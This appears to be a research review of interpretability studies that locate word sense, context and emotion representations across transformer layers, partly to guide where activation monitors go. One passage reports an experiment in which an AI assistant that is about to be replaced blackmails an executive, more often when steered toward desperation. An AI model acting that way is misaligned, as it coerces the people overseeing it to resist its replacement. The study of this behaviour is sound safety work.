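Most of the fall in the ratio happens early. By layer 10, roughly a quarter of the way up, the ratio in Llama-2-13B has nearly reached its overall minimum of 0.25. Word-in-Context accuracy peaks at a similar depth in the smaller Llama 2. The Llama-2-13B ratio then climbs back to almost 0.5 at half depth before falling again. In GPT-2, the ratio drops from 0.74 to 0.42 by layer 7, rises slightly and ends at 0.29. In BERT, it falls to 0.21 in the last layer. In ELECTRA, another bidirectional model, it reaches its minimum of 0.25 halfway up and more than doubles by the top. The ratio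 stays above zero at every layer of every model, so the word form always counts for more than the meaning by this measure.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for single MLP units whose average responses to a word's two senses differ by more than two standard deviations. Fewer than 1% of units met this threshold at any layer of the four smaller models, and the share hardly changed with depth. In GPT-2 it was 0.88% in the first layer and 0.72% in the last. The first-layer share may reflect chance rather than sense, because some words have only five sentences per sense. With five, about 1% of normally distributed units would pass by chance, although the rate is far lower for a typical word, which has ten.

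Information about a word's sense is also present outside the units most selective for it. On 20 ambiguous words in Wikipedia sentences, a classifier using the quarter of GPT-2's units most selective for sense was right 89.8% of the time. A classifier using units that seemed insensitive to sense was still right 83.6% of the time. The difference was largest in the early to middle layers.

Rizwan and colleagues also used SemCor labels to train a sense probe on Gemma 3 12B. The probe had to choose among the 1,000 most frequent senses in the training texts. Its accuracy dipped at mid-depth and partly recovered in the second half of the network, but never exceeded its accuracy at earlier layers, in either the base model or the instruction-tuned one. They suggest that late vectors represent the meaning of the whole text more than that of the individual token. A simpler possibility is that the dip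 partly reflects token identity, which is also hardest to read at mid-depth in these models, since a probe that recognises a word can guess its most common sense without using the context. Conditional probing, which compares a probe given only the embedding with one given the embedding and a layer's vector, would show how much of the curve comes from context.

### Single objects, pairs and analogies

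Picking a sense often takes just one clue. Other kinds of meaning depend on how several words fit together, and Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested whether these appear deeper. All the texts were very short. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, classifiers predicted three kinds of information:

- a property of one object, such as whether the apple in "An apple" is edible, with 300 objects and 20 properties;
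- a relation between two items, such as whether an object is likely to occur in a scene, or whether an animal eats a food;
- whether a four-part analogy is valid, as in "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

Object properties were most readable in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12 and analogies in layers 10 to 15. Object properties are lexical meaning, since an apple is edible in almost any sentence. Even so, they were not most readable at the embedding, perhaps because the first layers were combining word pieces into whole words.

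The test of animals and food is the most convincing evidence for relations. Bogdan trained the classifier on plant-eaters and tested it on meat-eaters, or the reverse. A classifier that had only learned that leaves get eaten would be wrong about a wolf. To succeed, the classifier needed information about whether the two words fit together, and it performed best at layer 10. The difference between relations and analogies is weaker evidence for a hierarchy, because there were only fifty analogies, the two ranges of layers overlap, and Bogdan calls the difference subtle.

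The depth at which a property became readable also depended on which word the classifier read. When about 100 words of filler followed the text and the classifier read the last word of the filler, it could still recover properties of the opening words, but from deeper layers. Late layers can evidently carry simple facts about earlier words, such as that a word names something edible, so what a classifier reads from a late layer isn't necessarily abstract.

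In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33. The peaks were clearest in the outputs of attention and the MLPs. During the dip between them, information about text buried behind filler became easier to read. The model may briefly draw on the wider text before updating its local representations, but the experiment didn't test this. Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in the larger DeepSeek-V2.5, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

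### Merging tokens into words and phrases

If a layer had finished composing a word or phrase, the layers above might need only the finished unit and not its parts. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested this by merging. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of all the tokens in a word, or in a phrase found by a parser, with a single vector. They then let the model finish the task, such as naming the term that fits a definition. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so any drop in accuracy comes from the merging. With averaging at the level of words, the drops in percentage points were:

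| Model | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |

Merging whole phrases did more damage, especially when the task was to supply a synonym or a broader term. Accuracy also fluctuated from layer to layer instead of improving steadily. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread across the network. They propose that training rewards only the final prediction and so does not push a model to combine tokens early.

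This result need not contradict Bogdan's peaks, because the two experiments test different things. A classifier succeeds if a vector contains the relation between two words, whereas merging is harmless only if later layers don't need the separate tokens. A model could fully represent "river bank" at "bank" by a quarter of depth and still use "river" later for some other purpose. The general decline in damage with depth is also weak evidence about composition, because a late merge leaves fewer layers to disturb, and the answer may already have formed at the end of the prompt. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma's larger drop at 75%, which is better evidence that composition continues late.

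Controls suggest that linguistic units matter. In fine-tuned Llama 3 3B at 25% depth, accuracy averaged 69% after merging by words and 39% after merging tokens at random. Another control kept the text at its original length by repeating the merged vector at each of the word's positions. This should have been less disruptive, but accuracy fell to 3%. By the method's own definition, a word with a single token should stay unchanged, so a drop this large raises doubts about what the intervention disturbs. Keeping only the last token's vector lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 95 points at 25% depth, even though patching in related models shows that the last token represents the whole word well before that. The experiment is good evidence that later layers still rely on separate tokens, but it does little to establish the depth at which any given meaning forms.

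### Peak, onset and saturation

Part of the disagreement over depth comes from summarising a whole curve by one number. Let a(l) be a probe's accuracy at layer l:

peak = the layer where a(l) is highest

onset = the first layer where a(l) clearly exceeds a baseline

saturation = the first layer where a(l) has made most of its eventual gain

In Leung's negation task, where "not" reverses an adjective, the depth at which the sense becomes readable ranges from 8% to 31%, depending on how "readable" is defined. Accuracy first exceeds 0.625, two standard errors above chance for 64 test prompts, at layer 2 (8% of depth). It drops below that threshold at layer 3, then stays above it from layer 4 (15%). Nine-tenths of the gain is in place by layer 6 (23%), and accuracy peaks at layer 8 (31%).

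An average over the curve has a problem of its own. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports peak depth alongside a centre of mass, in which accuracy weights each layer:

CoM = Σ l · a(l) / Σ a(l)

A probe that is equally accurate at every layer has its centre of mass at exactly half depth, so a result near 50% may mean that the information is present at every layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff avoid this ambiguity by first subtracting the worst layer's score.

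In the Llama models, word sense is most readable in roughly the first third of the network when measured at the word itself with whole-vector similarity. It starts to become readable earlier, but nobody has located the onset precisely. Llama-3.2-3B's vectors are already 0.48 apart in the early group of layers, compared with 0.55 in the middle group, but that distance also includes every other effect of context. Saturation hardly applies because the curves fall after the peak.

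The direction that encodes a concept can also keep changing after the layer where a probe first finds it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) finds that a concept's direction stops changing at 78% of depth on average. The concepts it studies are not word senses, and the depth varies widely, with two separate clusters among the smallest models. Still, the result suggests that a probe trained at a quarter of depth may work well there and fail a few layers higher, where the same information is encoded in a different direction.

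## When does the wider context reach a word that is neutral in itself?

One nearby clue is often enough to settle a word's sense, but recognizing the fraud in the sentence about a loan in a dead brother's name takes several words together. Neutral words in that sentence, such as "wrote" and "to", don't suggest fraud on their own. To find the depth at which a situation affects the vectors of such words, researchers use prompts that place the same passage, word for word, in different circumstances.

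The most detailed experiments of this kind concern emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the residual stream that correspond to emotions, then followed them across tokens and layers.

### Building the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The instructions told it to convey the emotion without naming it or using a direct synonym. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and, at each layer, averaged the residual-stream vectors from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for emotion e at layer l is

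v_e(l) = average of h(l) over the stories about e − average of h(l) over all emotions

To remove influences unrelated to emotion, they also ran neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which the resulting vectors varied, and removed these directions from v_e(l). The result works like a linear probe. The further a token's vector extends along v_e(l), the more active the emotion is at that token and layer.

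A story about grief shares much of its vocabulary with other stories about grief even when it never names the emotion, so leaving out the name doesn't make the stories a test of context. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) represented each story by the average of its word vectors, which don't change with context. These averages separated each of twelve emotions from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A different model had written the stories from the same instructions.

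Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found something similar in Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers. Hollowell built all 171 emotion vectors from the embedding table alone and compared the pattern of similarities between them with the pattern about two-thirds of the way up the model. The match was 0.88, where 1 means identical. The pleasantness of an emotion was already partly readable from the embeddings, with a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, against 0.72 at the higher layer. Intensity was mostly absent, with a correlation of 0.18 against 0.67.

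An emotion vector can respond to a sad story just because the words are sad. Matched prompts control for this by keeping nearly all the words the same. Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors cannot account for prompts in which only a quantity changes, and expects tests like these to give the best evidence about the model itself.

### A marriage, a dose, a negation and a friend

In the first experiment, a user has been married for ten years, and things have lately been either "really hard" or "really good". Both versions continue with the same sentence about throwing a big anniversary party. At "hard" and "good", the activation of the "happy" vector differed most in the early layers, as expected for words with such different connotations. In the party sentence, the early layers showed almost no difference, but the late layers still did. This late-layer difference peaked at "throwing",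 stayed small through the rest of the sentence, and was very large at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. "Throwing" is neutral here, so its vector must have received information about the state of the marriage from earlier tokens.

The second experiment changes a single digit. A user feels great after taking 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol (paracetamol), has no more pain and asks for help getting more. The lower dose is safe, but the higher one can be fatal. The early layers showed no clear difference in the "terrified" vector at the digit. Neither "1" nor "8" is frightening by itself, and no layer could represent an overdose at the digit because a left-to-right model has not yet processed "mg" or "Tylenol". The difference grew in the later layers and peaked sharply at the colon before the reply.

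This is the hardest of the four results to explain by vocabulary, because the danger depends on the number, the unit and the drug together, and the user's words are cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues also varied quantities in other prompts and concluded that the vectors followed the meaning of the situation rather than the numbers.

The third experiment compares a user who reports a feeling with one who denies having it. The paper gives two descriptions of the result, which concern different tokens:

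- The main text describes "now", the last word of the user's statement, where early layers already distinguish the two versions. At the colon before the reply, the distinction appears only in later layers.
- The figure's caption describes the emotion word itself, where both versions have similar activation in early layers. By the late layers, activation has dropped to near zero in the negated version and remains strongly positive in the other.

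Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different depths for negation. According to the caption, the model resolves negation in the middle to late layers, yet the two versions already differ at "now" in the early layers. This could be because an early attention head copies information about "not" to "now", which would make the versions differ before the model has applied the negation to the feeling. The experiment doesn't test this, so the depth of negation in Claude remains unsettled. Leung's negation task gave percentages, but for a much smaller model.

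The fourth experiment uses 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both again. At the emotion words, the matching vectors were active from the early layers onward. At a later reference to one of the people, such as "her" for a calm friend, the vector for that person's emotion had low activation in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model has to connect the pronoun with the right person, because both emotions occur in the text and copying any nearby emotion word to "her" would not produce this result. This fits the early studies of BERT, which found coreference in the later layers.

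The pattern extends beyond emotions. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares identical tokens that a model used in different types of reasoning step. Their vectors were mixed in early layers, separated by step type in the middle to late layers, and became more mixed again in the last layer. Blocking attention to the preceding text weakened the signal for step type, so at least part of that signal came from context.

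### Do the experiments locate a depth?

Sofroniew and colleagues give few numerical depths, mostly describing layers as "early", "early-middle" or "middle-late". Most of their other analyses use a single layer about two-thirds of the way up. Anthropic has not published the number of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One comparison across depth used 14 evenly spaced layers from a central portion of the network, so even the lowest might lie above 15% depth. The experiments show that context reaches neutral words later than it reaches words that express an emotion, but they can't show whether anything changes at 15%.

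Studies of open models give percentages of depth, but these differ widely. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the similarities between emotions changed little through the first 22 layers, then shifted sharply at layers 22 to 26, counting from 0 (50% to 59% of depth). Each emotion's own name also began to rank higher in this region when Hollowell applied the logit lens to the emotion vectors. Its median rank among 256,000 tokens improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23.

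van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, with nine stories per emotion. In each layer they took the direction along which the emotion vectors varied most and correlated it with human ratings of pleasantness. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42 (31% or 38%), depending on which stories they used, and then collapsed. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero until about half depth and exceeded 0.60 at layer 21 of 32 (66%).

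Gemma-4-E4B probably retained the information despite the collapse, because the similarities between emotions hardly changed across the same layers. Pleasantness may have stopped being the main direction of variation. All these figures also come from vectors averaged over whole stories, so they show how models organise emotions at different depths but give little evidence of when an emotion reaches a particular neutral word.

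Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether Claude uses the emotion vectors. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early snapshot of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, scaled to 5% of the typical length of a residual-stream vector, raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. The vectors clearly affect behaviour, but the researchers intervened throughout the scenario, so the test doesn't show whether the trace of context at a single word such as "throwing" has any effect.

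### How far back each layer draws on context

Another approach is to remove the earlier text and see which layers change. In 2023, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind proposed that the first 10–20% of layers specialise in processing nearby tokens, and that only later layers use text more than about ten tokens back. This range includes 15%, but it was a hypothesis the team set out to test.

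They took passages from a large text collection and ran each one twice, once in full and once with only the last few tokens. For the sentence about the fraudulent loan, a five-token version would be "and wrote to the bank", which contains nothing about the loan or the dead brother. At each layer, they compared the two vectors for the last token:

similarity(l) = cos(h_full(l) − μ(l), h_short(l) − μ(l))

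Here μ(l) is the average vector over all tokens, which they subtracted to remove what all the vectors in a layer have in common.

With five tokens of context, similarity was high in the first layers, fell gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, then roughly levelled off before rising in the final layer. It was below 1 even at the start, so distant context already had some effect, and the team therefore called the pattern a "soft specialisation". The post gives layer numbers rather than fractions of the network's depth, but the gradual decline doesn't support a sharp boundary at any depth.

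Nearby words already had a large effect on the vectors after layer 0. As a check, the team also cut the text down to the current token alone. The resulting vectors were much less similar to the full-text vectors than the five-token ones were. The high similarity between the five-token and full-text vectors in the early layers therefore isn't just a result of each layer making only a small change to the token's own embedding.

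The averages hide large differences between kinds of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, similarity was extremely high for most alphabetic tokens, notably lower for common words such as "the" and "it", and substantially lower for punctuation. The team suggested that pieces of words must first go through detokenization, while a comma or a pronoun can take in information from further back at once. Part of the effect could be an artefact, because models sometimes turn an early full stop or line break into a "resting position" with a very large vector, and truncating the text can move a punctuation mark into that role.

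Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, studied individual MLP neurons in a six-layer model. They took the texts that activated each neuron most and progressively removed the preceding tokens. On average over 100 neurons per layer, activation depended on much longer context in later layers. A lookup table that predicted whether a neuron would fire from the current token alone had a precision of 0.45 in the first layer and 0.20 in the last. The model's first layer ends at 17% of depth, so the experiment can't show what happens around 15%.

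Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated how much information the vectors in Llama 3.2-1B carry. They took vectors at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 in 262,144 texts and trained a second network to compress them into on-off values. The entropy of these values, a measure of how much they vary from text to text, rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers it levelled off after more tokens, and Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has an implicit context window.

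The result doesn't establish that a layer uses a fixed stretch of recent text, although the word "window" suggests it. Entropy measures the total amount of information, so it could level off because new information displaces old, even if the layer still draws on distant tokens. Cho and colleagues say they have no evidence that the windows are contiguous.

### Detecting an implausible ending

A word can also be ordinary in itself but wrong for its sentence. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested Phi-2, a 32-layer causal model, on 1,520 sentences. Half ended plausibly, as in "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half implausibly, for instance with "sunlight" instead of "bread". A probe at each layer had to distinguish the plausible sentences from the implausible ones.

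The probe did poorly in the lowest third of the layers. It reliably beat chance only from layer 18 to layer 30 (56% to 94% of depth), and its AUROC peaked at 0.723 at layer 22 (69%). Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou conclude that the model detects the violation only after it has integrated a good deal of context.

The low scores in the early layers are weak evidence for this, because the researchers gave the probe only a single value for each sentence, the average of every number in every token's vector. A clear signal at the last word could disappear in that average. Another measure in the same study did show a difference in layers 1 to 6, where the vectors for implausible sentences spread over slightly more dimensions than those for plausible ones (up to 1.9 more, at layer 5).

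A probe on the full vector of the last word would have the opposite problem. If "sunlight" appears only as an implausible ending and "bread" only as a plausible one, the probe can classify the endings from the embedding alone. A better test would use each final word equally often in both roles, as Leung's negation task did with its adjectives.

### Why the token matters as much as the layer

In the marriage experiment, the onset of the difference between the two prompts depends on the token, so no single onset describes the whole prompt. The onset is in the early layers at "good" and "hard", perhaps even at the embedding, and comes later at "throwing". The tokens before "good" and "hard" have no onset because the two prompts are still identical there.

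The same layer can also carry different information at neighbouring tokens. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares "The capital of Japan is" with "The currency of Japan is" by subtracting one vector from the other and applying the logit lens to the difference. At "Japan", the model predicts "is" for both prompts, so the subtraction cancels that prediction. In the late layers, the remaining difference reflects the kind of question, favouring words about places in one direction and words about money in the other. The answers appear one token later, at "is", where the difference favours the names of capital cities, such as "Tokyo", and of currencies, such as "yen".

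Claude shows a similar split between the user's message and the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one the researchers expected in the reply, such as a user casually mentioning weeks of chest pain. The activations of the emotion vectors at the user's last punctuation mark were almost uncorrelated with those at the colon before the reply (0.11). Activations at the colon predicted the emotion in the first 20 tokens of the reply much better than those at the punctuation mark did (0.87 against 0.59). A monitor for what the model is about to do would therefore work better at the colon, while one for the user's state might work better within the user's message.

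Information can be missing from a token even in the deepest layers, because attention lets later tokens retrieve it directly from the position where it was stored. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that would read a speaker's emotion at every token, including in passages where it was hidden or irrelevant. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe identified one of 15 emotions with 39% to 83% accuracy, where chance is 7%. But on ordinary documents, it activated most strongly on passages with little emotional content, and the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training data. They suggest that the model may store the emotion in the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed, although a non-linear representation is also possible.

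Choosing the word that names a concept doesn't solve the problem either. Hollowell ran ordinary documents through Gemma 2 27B and, at the layer two-thirds of the way up, recorded where in the text each emotion vector was most active. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time.

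## Do the layers divide into distinct stages?

The kinds of information discussed so far appear at different depths. Models assemble words in the first few layers, a word's sense is clearest in roughly the first third of the layers in Llama models, and information about the wider situation may not reach a neutral word until the middle or late layers. Some researchers have proposed that these changes fall into a few stages shared by most language models. Clear boundaries between stages would help anyone placing a monitor, because the same relative depth would then correspond to much the same stage in every model.

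### Removing and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages. A later revision of the paper covers 16 causal models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main experiments disturb one layer at a time. In the first, the researchers skip a layer, so that the residual stream passes it unchanged:

h(l+1) = h(l)

In the second, they run two neighbouring layers in the wrong order. They then compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model.

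The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy on the most likely next token after one layer was removed or two were swapped, but the damage varied widely by layer. Removing the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. The models tolerated both kinds of change well in the layers in between, where swapping two layers did less harm than removing one.

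Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to get the following scheme.

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | join nearby tokens into words and names | removing the first layer is disastrous; attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | up to about 50% | build up meaning from context | word-sense probes improve while next-token predictions stay uncertain |
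| Prediction ensembling | from about 50% | turn that meaning into candidate next tokens | predictions sharpen; "prediction neurons" appear and peak near 85% |
| Residual sharpening | last 10% or so | rule out unlikely tokens | "suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

The two kinds of neuron differ in what they write to the residual stream. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector w_out. Multiplying that vector by the model's output matrix W_U shows how the neuron would shift the score of every token in the vocabulary:

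effect on token scores = W_U w_out

A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. To test the last stage, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made predictions more confident, and repeating blocks at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores.

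The layer-removal results separate the two ends of the network from the middle, but they don't divide the middle into stages. If anything, the middle has no strict order of operations, because the model still works when neighbouring layers there are swapped. A layer may also be dispensable because its update is small compared with what the residual stream already holds. The boundary at half depth comes from the logit lens and from counting neurons, both of which track progress towards predicting the next token. A model could start predicting the next token at half depth and still be adding contextual meaning.

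Lad and colleagues also describe the first layer as a function of the current token alone. Its input depends only on that token, but its attention can already read earlier ones, and the Google DeepMind team found that nearby words had a large effect on the vectors after that layer. The team's word-sense probe peaked around the middle of the network, later than the 25–34% depth that Liu and colleagues found in Llama 2 by comparing whole vectors, so the evidence for even a single stage varies with the method. Lad and colleagues call the stage boundaries approximate and accept that one layer may take part in several stages. They present the scheme as a hypothesis in the abstract of the 2025 conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

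### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed three bands of layers instead of four stages. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, bases this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee also worked on the four-stage paper, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The older logit lens works as if every layer used the same coordinates as the last one. The J-lens estimates how the coordinates change. Suppose someone nudges the vector at one position in layer l. The layers above pass the nudge on, and it changes the final vectors at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this change for small nudges. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over a thousand prompts, over all positions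 t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l)(t), for t′ ≥ t

To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final normalisation and output matrix:

lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) h(l)))

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing J(l) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a high score means the vector tends to make the model produce that token at some point, not necessarily next.

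In one example, Claude copies a sentence about an old painting while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens gives "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine" in the middle layers, and "orange" ranks first over a range of layers. In the final layers, the lens gives "edly", the rest of the word. When the instruction is instead to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the lens gives "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" at successively deeper layers. Apart from "edly", these words are unrelated to the painting, so the lens is picking up information from the instruction at an unrelated word.

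### Three bands with boundaries near 38% and 92%

Gurnee and colleagues call the early layers "sensory", the middle layers the "workspace" and the last layers "motor". The names come from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared store that many brain processes can use.

The first sign of the bands is a comparison between layers. At each layer, the lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. The researchers compute the similarities between all these directions, which gives a table K for each layer, and then compare the tables for two layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA):

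CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centred tables. A value of 1 means the tokens relate to each other in the same way at both layers. The values form an early block covering about a third of the network, a long middle block and a short late one. Lad and colleagues had also seen blocks when they applied CKA to the activations of smaller models.

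Four further measurements locate the boundaries.

| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next prediction | almost never | slowly more often | jumps steeply |
| Whether a few tokens score far above the rest | no | yes | less so |
| Whether the same token stays on top at nearby positions | hardly more than chance | often | falls back towards chance |
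| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens directions span | small | large | larger still |

The second row uses excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values. For lens scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

excess kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

When the lens scores contain no clear signal, they look like a bell curve, which has an excess kurtosis of 0. The third row separates lasting content from momentary content. In a passage about a fraudulent loan, for example, a representation of fraud could persist over many words, while the prediction of the next word changes at each one.

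These boundaries are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers and relabelled them from 0 to 100, so neighbouring samples are about 4.2 points apart. The layer they call 38 is at 37.5%, and the sample below it is at 33.3%. The change could happen abruptly at any layer between the two or be spread over all of them. They acknowledge that skipping layers makes the blocks look sharper than they are, and that some models have a more gradual transition, with smaller blocks inside the main ones. They also call their choice of upper boundary somewhat post hoc, because they have no definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one.

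### Blending two countries

All the evidence above depends on the lens. One experiment tests the lower boundary without it. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two country names. If e_A and e_B are the names' embeddings, the starting vector is

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At α = 0 the word is purely country B, at α = 1 it is purely country A, and in between it is a blend that no real token has. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, the researchers measured how far the blended word's vector had moved along the line from the vector for B to the vector for A. In symbols, with h_α for the vector that the blend produces at that layer:

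share = (h_α − h_0) · (h_1 − h_0) / ‖h_1 − h_0‖²

In the early layers, the share was roughly proportional to α, so a word that began as 30% country A stayed at about 30%. From about 38% of depth, the vector was close to one country or the other. As α increased, the vector switched abruptly between them at a threshold that varied from trial to trial, and the switch was about as sharp in all later layers. For even blends, the vector was close to one country in some sentences and to the other in the rest, with few in between.

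This is the best evidence that something changes near 38% in Claude, because it doesn't rely on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak et al., who found similar sharp switches in the middle layers of other models given blended inputs. But blended embeddings never occur in normal use. A real token has one identity from the start, so the model may seldom need to make this choice.

The experiment also concerns which word is present, and the sentence gives no reason to prefer either country. The result therefore doesn't show that the model settles on one meaning of "bank" at 38% depth. The embedding of "bank" is a kind of blend of its two meanings, and the surrounding words select between them. In Llama models, those words have already made the senses readable before that depth.

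### Are the early layers empty, or does the lens fail there?

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lens usually produces noise. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell which of two explanations is right. The early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form the lens can't read, because a single average matrix poorly approximates so many remaining layers.

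The four measurements agree, but they can't settle this because they all use the same matrices J(l). If those matrices are poor in the early layers, all four measurements will show a change at the depth where the matrices improve. The blending experiment shows some sign of content below the boundary. When the word was an ordinary country name, the lens began to show that country after only a few layers, while the ambiguous blends remained unreadable until 38% depth. The early content may be little more than the word's identity, but it means the early band isn't completely empty.

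Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, found a property of Llama 3.1 8B that may explain why a Jacobian lens would struggle early on. They computed the Jacobian of each of the 32 layers and multiplied them together, from a starting layer l to the top:

P(l) = J_31 · J_30 · … · J_l

They then measured how many directions dominate this product. Each direction i has a gain σ_i, the factor by which the remaining layers stretch a nudge along it:

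effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ²

The matrix's effective rank, out of 4,096 dimensions, was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole network, with most of the drop coming from the early layers. An early-layer lens built from such a low-rank matrix would show little except the effects of a few directions.

A low effective rank shows that some directions have much larger effects than the rest, but the rest may still carry information that a probe could read. Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven directions survive from one end of the network to the other is therefore too strong. If seven directions had a gain of 1,000 and the other 4,089 a gain of 1, the effective rank would still be about 7, although no nudge would shrink on its way through the network.

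The J-lens leaves out most of the residual stream at every depth. In Claude's middle layers, about 25 lens directions are active at a typical position, and together they explain no more than 10% of the variation in the residual stream vectors. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions across many layers, Claude almost entirely lost the ability to answer questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, but it could still classify sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. A monitor is also a classifier, and it can use the variation that the lens directions don't explain. In the same model, Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors already responded to a preceding "not" in layers they described as early.

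One result suggests that the model changes across layers, as well as the lens. Gurnee and colleagues fed lens directions into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. The ratio was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle and fell again near the end. The middle layers therefore seem to be especially sensitive to lens directions. Below 38% depth, though, we would also expect a ratio of 1 if the lens had picked out the wrong directions.

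### An outside review and a failed test on GPT-2

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher for a public review of the work. The reviewer and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the experiments. The reviewer accepts that models store intermediate results in a common form, and treats the lens as a noisy way to read them that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. The reviewer finds the arithmetic results especially persuasive because the steps of a calculation appear in successive groups of layers in the right order, and the same groups appear in an appendix to the paper that uses concept directions that don't come from the lens.

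The review and replication are good evidence that the middle layers of a model from another company also hold readable intermediate results. They provide much less evidence about the boundaries between stages. The reviewer noted that sampling only some layers makes it hard to know how sharp the boundaries are, and the replication wasn't designed to locate them.

An independent experimenter got a very different result on GPT-2 when comparing the J-lens with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the token that the model would eventually predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of the 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, and virtually tied at the other. The code passed two basic checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when given an identity matrix, and its derivatives matched numerical estimates. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference.

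The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and in Claude too it almost never does so in the early layers. The experimenter therefore also tested tokens up to five positions ahead. The J-lens again did worse than the logit lens, which is a more serious failure because this test should have favoured it. The result may not apply to Claude, since Anthropic doesn't know whether small models have a workspace at all, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

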